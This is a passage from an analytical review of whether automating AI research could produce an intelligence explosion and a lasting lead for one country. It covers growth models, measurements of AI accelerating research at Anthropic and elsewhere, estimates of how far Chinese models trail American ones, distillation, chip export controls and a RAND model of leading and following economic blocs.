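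Epoch, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that we should expect some complementarity in AI research too. It also says that nobody has a good estimate of how strong the effect is. If the bottleneck is weak, software might improve a great deal before the acceleration stops, and a temporary burst might be all that A needs.

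Eth and Davidson respond to the objection by arguing that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run an experiment of that size. This helps if the useful experiments stay the same size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better software improves the largest models in the same proportion as the experiments, so a company can run no more experiments at the frontier than before.

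Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that their experiments could keep shrinking relative to frontier models. Eth and Davidson also expect them to find bugs before a run starts, stop uninformative runs early and concentrate on prompts and tools, which need few chips. These savings are plausible, but nobody knows how large they would be.

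A historical study by Gundlach and colleagues, one of Tadepalli's four sources on efficiency, further supports the objection. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Of the nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain they could account for between 2012 and 2023, all but a factor of 2.6 depended on models getting larger. If only that factor of 2.6 were available with a fixed stock of chips, r would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues explain the result differently, suggesting that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed stock, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

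The same assumption matters in models of the whole economy. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a growth model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, but the calculation assumes that the tasks only people can do don't create bottlenecks. The article treats such bottlenecks as important, although automating new tasks fast enough could offset them.

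### Training time and coordination

A new model can take months to train, which is too slow for an explosion whose doublings last days. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but probably not prevent it.

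Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises the more general problem that some steps in research have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so adding researchers does not always speed up progress. The usual models assume that it does, however many researchers there already are. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. A million AI researchers would also need enough different things to do and a way to combine their results.

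The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. If they improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion takes longer. If they only just keep up with the technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. An explosion on fixed inputs therefore still requires that software has improved faster than research effort in the past, but that is no longer enough. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and start with the same knowledge, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit without removing it.

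### Revenue and missing data

Fixing the number of chips isolates the software loop but leaves out the main way customers could help a country stay in the race. Cunningham and colleagues add this channel in a fuller version of their model, where better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. Together, this economic loop and the software loop can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Foreign sales could therefore be decisive if the software loop is slightly too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, but would matter less if it is strong. AI companies currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, which weakens the link between sales and chips for as long as that funding lasts.

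Growth models can show that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, and can also show which measurements matter most. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

These growth models cannot provide a reliable value of r for the situation the argument describes. The available data come from years in which people did most of the research and had more chips every year, while the argument concerns AI researchers whose supply of chips may be fixed. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute and does not allow for AI taking over every task.

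Watching the pace of progress also would not establish whether AI self-improvement is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that AI can improve quickly for other reasons, without amplifying itself.

Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary the number of researchers and amount of computing power each team gets. This would be expensive, but it would directly test whether more thinking can make up for fewer chips.

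## Experiments on how much AI speeds up AI research

Growth models require an estimate of how much AI already contributes to AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested skill at choosing experiments separately from programming. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research and compared their results with attempts by 24 human experts. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem.

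### TasteVal

The problems included selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The participant, human or AI, only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back, so a participant could not score higher by being a better programmer. Each attempt was limited to one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, with 40 hours of computing and 120 hours overall. At least two experts attempted each problem, without AI help in planning experiments or interpreting results, and each model made six attempts.

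Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time that two participants need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's estimated multiplier is 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

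Among frontier models, the multiplier, which measures the saving in computing time, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

The two can differ this much because the last improvements take longest. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of the final score after 10 hours and takes another 30 hours to achieve the rest. A model that takes 40 hours to reach 90% has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's multiplier is four times as high, although its result is only 11% better. The saving still matters if chips limit research, because halving the computing time needed per discovery helps a laboratory as much as having chips that run experiments twice as fast.

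The tasks were easier than frontier research in some ways. Each used one chip and had a quick, reliable score, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a newly invented component. Most of the stronger submissions combined known techniques, as did most of the experts' submissions, and the experts invented nothing new either.

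Jaffe and Sherburn also added experimental skill, which Cunningham and colleagues had left out of their calculation. The self-improvement loop would then sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers, but only if AI directs every experiment and people receive none of the research budget. If people still receive a third of the budget, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

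### The estimate for Anthropic and the November forecast

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster a whole company is improving its models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. The main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

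The result depends on how one analyses the scores and which model one treats as the start of the faster trend. Alternative methods gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's own earlier figures gave a speed-up of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

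METR then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A new training method could still explain some of it. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have gained 14 points a year since they appeared in September 2024, while other models gained 6. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

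The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, based its estimate on METR's and took no measurements of its own at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined the doubling with the 80% guess and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

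They used this figure and other data from Anthropic to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
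| Extend the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full forecasting model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, previously gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

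The methods agree partly because they use much of the same evidence from one company. The same calculation gives an AI speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7 if it starts from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. When the full model has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, it also predicts a later date. The forecast is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it does not independently confirm that estimate.

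### Code, tasks and overall progress

Much of the laboratories' own evidence measures how much code AI writes or how fast it finishes a task, not how much it speeds up overall progress.

A hypothetical researcher spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on other work. AI then writes 90% of the code and makes coding ten times as fast. The coding takes 2 hours but the other work still takes 20, so the researcher finishes a 40-hour week's work in 22 hours, about 1.8 times as fast as before.

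AI speeds up research progress less than it speeds up researchers, because research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that researchers' work and experimental compute are about equally important, so that software progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. If researchers work 1.8 times as fast, software progress is about 1.35 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and coding tools do not speed up that growth in compute. If software accounts for 60% of overall progress, overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

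Even if coding took no time, this researcher would be only twice as fast and overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. If METR is right about the doubling and AI caused most of it, AI must be speeding up much besides coding. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast and researchers to work four to nine times as fast. The requirement has since risen to perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which is the effect that r measures in the growth models.

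Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a different guess for the required speed-up, about 5 times, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic had said that the requirement was roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing, or about 40 times if the observed figure was 4. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of 12, which would be enough on the lower estimates but far too little on Anthropic's.

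The figures for code are the largest. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems as of May 2026, and the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold increase could mean either that coding became at least 23 times as fast and other work now holds researchers back, or that coding sped up much less and extra code remained very useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The amount of code alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since some of it may be worth little.

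Results for individual tasks vary just as much. BeInCrypto reports that in a test of making a program run faster, Claude achieved a 52-fold improvement and skilled people a fourfold one. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff give agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete only 46% of them. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI also says that its agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher works. Even if that work is as good as a person's, several agents working in parallel add less than one researcher who thinks four times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures and notes that people still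 set the priorities and judge the ideas.

Controlled trials of developers could avoid some of these problems, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's 2025 trial, now mainly of historical interest, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the sample probably missed those who gained most from it. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It concluded in February that AI probably helped developers more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

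Surveys are easier to run than experiments, but respondents struggle to estimate their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's own survey that month asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced, because people can use AI to finish extra tasks of little value.

Anthropic's figures for overall progress are more relevant to the argument. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its progress "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section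 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

### Whether the first laboratory would pull away

If AI doubles the leading country's pace of research, the effect on its lead depends on whether and when its rival's pace doubles too. If country A is six months ahead of country B and B never speeds up, A's lead grows within a year to 18 months of progress at the old pace. If B speeds up six months after A, it stays six months behind, but the capability gap is wider. If both speed up at once, B needs only three months to reach A's current level.

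None of these studies shows which case applies. TasteVal compares models with people, and METR examined one company. OpenAI's reports suggest that at least two American laboratories are automating research at about the same time, which makes it less likely that one will pull far ahead. The reports offer little evidence about a Chinese follower with fewer chips.

The follower may also get some of the AI help that speeds up the leader. Opus 5.5, which achieved TasteVal's best result, was already available to customers, so Anthropic was not the only developer that could use it. A leader could keep its next model to itself, but Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model too. Anthropic said that it made redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests that some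 of what speeds up Anthropic's work would also work elsewhere.

Comparing laboratories would require the same measurements from each over time. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish one possible measurement, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's curve, released in December in response to OpenAI's. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, but it leaves out the later training, so it cannot show by itself which company has the better automated researcher.

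## Measurements of how far followers trail the leader

To measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, researchers take the best Chinese model, find out when an American model first matched its benchmark scores, and count the months in between. On one index, the best Chinese model was about three months behind in early December 2026.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI applied this method to its Capabilities Index for 2023 to 2025. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score and counted the time since the leading American model last scored the same or worse, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old.

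For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. Since January, the best open models have been four months behind closed ones on average, or 8 index points.

The gap in points has hardly changed. It was about 9 points in November 2025, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP based on values read off Epoch's chart. Eight points in four months is a rate of 24 points a year, well above the 14 a year that Epoch found for the best models since late 2024. Followers therefore seem to be closer in time but about as far behind in capability, which would be expected if the leaders had sped up. But one or two unusually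 large jumps by closed models could produce the same figures.

The most recent estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, and none had done so by 3 December, when the gap was 93 days. Any single figure therefore depends on the date of measurement. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had unveiled the model on 23 October, and counting from then gives a gap of 52 days.

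Followers are further behind at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as American models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

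Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the U.S.–China gap at two or three months, down from 12–14, but gives no method. Anthropic wrote in May that American systems were "at least several months" ahead and called such estimates uncertain. Graylin wants to narrow export controls and Anthropic wants to tighten them, so each estimate suits its author's recommendation.

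Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the average gap for the previous year at 10% to 15%. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The percentage gap also shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach a test's maximum score.

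| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
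| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | Second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic | Chinese and American models | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Graylin | Chinese and American models | Spring 2026 | 2 to 3 months |

### Kimi K3

The size of the gap depends on the test. Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July 2026. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios) reported that K3 also beat Sol and Fable 5 in blind tests of code for websites' user interfaces. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought K3 could narrow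 the gap to weeks.

A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports results on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target's machine. The American models managed it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

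The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest American models. The institutes called these results preliminary and based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They reported the difference in scores but did not convert it into months.

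Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, which may help explain why Kimi K3 was near the frontier in one test and so far behind in another. The company may also have concentrated on ordinary programming because customers pay for it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. That would make sense if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on output from the public versions of American models, which have safeguards that limit help with hacking. CAISI and AISI switched those safeguards off for their tests.

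The measured gap also depends on timing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. A follower three months behind would look very weak just after such a jump, even if it was about to make the same one. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched an American frontier model from June on three new simulated networks. The tests differed from July's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the large gap in July clearly did not mean that China would need years to catch up.

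### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a follower to catch up is to use what others publish, for example by taking a model that someone else has released and training it further. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem reports being told that Chinese laboratories do this with DeepSeek's open models. Graylin adds that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major models. A leader that keeps its own discoveries secret still cannot stop its followers from helping one another. The leader can also learn from its followers, as the American company Cursor did when it built a coding model on an earlier version of Kimi.

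Distillation requires access to the leader's model. If the leader refuses to serve Chinese companies, they can go through intermediaries that hide who is asking. SCSP reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
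| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods. They do not closely match the quality of the companies' models, since Moonshot made the best open model with about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba. A few well-chosen questions may be more useful than many ordinary ones, but the figures give little reason to think the amount of distillation determines who is ahead.

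In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Laboratories routinely distil their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

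Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from frontier models are a useful start for training a model to reason, but not the main source of Chinese progress. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

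Stealing the weights would give a follower the whole model immediately, even if the leader had never released it. The follower would avoid the cost of training the model but not of running it. If country B stole A's automated researcher and had a tenth of A's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies. Graylin thinks it is almost impossible to keep software secure, and cites reports of unauthorised access to Mythos and an accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Neither example involves stolen weights. Someone with access to Mythos can ask it questions without being able to copy it, and Claude Code is a separate program that works with the model.

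Followers can also obtain the leader's chips. Anthropic cites an American prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted to China, and a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. At the time, American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

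The new rule could slow Moonshot down considerably. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access. If, for example, Moonshot now releases a major model every six months and each is two months behind the frontier at release, its lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 14 months and average eight, even if each new model were still only two months behind at release. Other Chinese laboratories could release models of their own in the meantime if they still had enough chips.

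Chip controls may have larger effects that benchmarks don't capture. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. A company may gather enough chips to train one excellent model but have too few to run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes the same handicap and explains that laboratories with few chips can partly make up for it by using those chips more efficiently.

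Followers benefit from falling costs. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a user who can spend only a tenth as much per question has to wait about 11 months for the same performance. Some Chinese models already cost much less to run than the American models they match. On AISI's simulated networks, an attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. Low prices help a follower win customers, but they don't narrow its capability gap with the leader.

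### Whether clustering refutes a fast takeoff

In a post on X in August 2025, Sacks argued that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which should not happen if one of them had begun a rapid takeoff. He took this as evidence that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong.

His description still fits much of the later evidence. In October 2026, K3.1 Pro outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index from Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). A Chinese company can therefore be ahead of one leading American laboratory while trailing another by two months.

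The clustering of companies' scores in 2025 may only mean that no company had pulled away yet. In Bostrom's scenario, the leader is only six months ahead when its takeoff begins, and the growth models allow small gaps until AI does most of the research. People who expected a fast takeoff in 2028 and people who expected none would both have predicted similar scores in 2025. Overtaking among American companies is also weak evidence about China, which never led Epoch's index between 2023 and 2025.

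The argument becomes stronger if gaps stay small while AI does more of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, but so far the company has not pulled away. SCSP puts Fable 5 only 5 index points ahead of K3, and K3.1 Pro came out about two months after the American model it matched. This is some early evidence that doubling one laboratory's pace is not enough to leave the others behind. It may not hold for a much larger speed-up, or for a leader that stops selling its best models.

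### Whether controls could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic writes that if America and its allies block both distillation and access to restricted chips, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It reasons that Chinese laboratories would then have to rely on their own chips and would have far fewer than their American competitors.

This forecast requires Chinese progress to slow considerably. At the beginning of December 2026, the best Chinese model matched an American model from the beginning of September. For the gap to be 12 months at the end of 2028, Chinese models would have to match American models from the end of 2027. They would then have made 16 months of American progress in 25 months, which is a plausible slowdown. For the gap to be 24 months, they would have to match American models from the end of 2026, which means they would have made only four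 months of American progress in the same 25 months.

The lower end is therefore much easier to believe than the upper end. A sudden American acceleration would not necessarily widen the gap in months to either end, because Chinese laboratories would be catching up with models from before most of the acceleration. But it would make a gap of the same number of months a larger gap in capability.

Graylin objects that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening its controls. Anthropic can reply that Chinese companies got around the controls, and that the gap might have closed if there had been none. It cites executives at Chinese laboratories who say a shortage of chips is a main constraint. Neither side has seen what Chinese laboratories would achieve without American chips or models. The November rule could be a better test, but only if the government enforces it and Chinese companies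 don't find another way to get chips.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather know how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They distinguish Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that depend on the United States, such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If most Chinese progress is of the second kind, Chinese laboratories would slow down too once they had copied what there was to copy. If most of it is home-grown, they could overtake. A three-month gap is compatible with both.

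### Gaps after automation, and unreleased models

The same distinction matters if the leader speeds up. All the measured gaps come from a period when people still directed most research and American companies sold access to models near the frontier. A leader with automated researchers could keep both its models and their discoveries to itself. Followers would then have no new models to distil or papers to read, so they would have to steal the leader's work or do their own research. A gap that had stayed at three months could then widen quickly.

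The measured gap still gives a rough estimate of when a follower could automate its own research. If country B's models trail A's by three months, B might have its first automated researcher about three months after A, provided that the benchmarks measure the right abilities. What B could do with it depends on how many copies and experiments B can run, and benchmarks don't measure either.

Unreleased models make even this estimate uncertain. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the published scores earlier with private models. If laboratory A finishes a model in January but releases it in April, and laboratory B finishes and releases an equal model in July, the public gap is three months but the real gap is six. A has also had the three months before release to use the model for research. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so at least one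 frontier model was in use before the public could buy it.

China may have hidden models too. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models proprietary. If so, comparing open models with closed ones exaggerates how far behind China is, and the error is larger if a Chinese laboratory keeps its best system secret. Hidden American models have the opposite effect, and the public cannot tell which effect is larger.

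## Economic models of a leading and a following bloc

Country B could match country A's AI models within three months and still fall behind economically if A ran more copies and earned more from each. In a RAND model published in February 2026, Sytsma examines when such a gap closes and when it becomes self-reinforcing. The model compares a leading and a following bloc, and assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task and stays under its operators' control. It covers income but not military power.

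### Three gaps

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, is the gap in how much a unit of labour, human or AI, produces. The deployment gap, z, is the gap in how much AI labour each bloc uses per person. The hardware gap, h, is the gap in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI labour.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. When investment follows productivity quickly and hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person, y, is x + z. A leader with technology twice as good and deployment three times as high then has six times the follower's income per person. When investment is slow, y is at first only 70% of x + z, and it rises to the full sum as the leader builds more factories and equipment.

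The technology gap changes like this:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h)

Here φ is a temporary head start in research. λ₁ is the effect of the technology gap's size on the gap's growth. It is negative if the follower's copying closes the gap, and positive in an intelligence explosion. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI. It multiplies the smaller of z and h, because a bloc can't learn from using systems it lacks the hardware to run.

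The equation for deployment is:

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

ξ is a temporary head start in deployment, and ρ measures how far better technology leads to wider use. λ₂ is always negative, because the leader runs out of new uses and the follower adopts the old ones. The last term slows deployment when it outruns hardware.

Hardware follows a similar rule:

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

ψ is another temporary head start, μ measures how much of an income advantage goes into hardware, and λ₃ is negative because the follower builds data centres too.

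The experience and the money that country B gets from its large market share would enter the model through β and μ respectively.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Once the head starts have faded, the gaps either shrink towards zero or keep growing. Any positive λ₁ makes them grow. If λ₁ is negative, they can still grow if deployment or hardware reinforces the lead strongly enough. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if:

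βρ > λ₁λ₂

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, a loop in which use improves technology and better technology brings more use. The right side measures how quickly the technology and deployment gaps would close without that loop. If both gaps would close at 20% a year, the right side is 0.04. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, which makes the left side 0.09, but disappears if both are 0.1, which makes it 0.01.

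When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the condition becomes:

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

In this case, the leader's income buys hardware, which allows more use, which improves the technology and raises income again. A shortage of chips protects the leader because it can afford more of them than the follower. But the condition is demanding. If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to exceed 0.6, and the model only allows values up to 1.

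### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. The simulations combine four lengths of head start with fast and slow investment, and each combination has 500 runs.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays under 100-fold | 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
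| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
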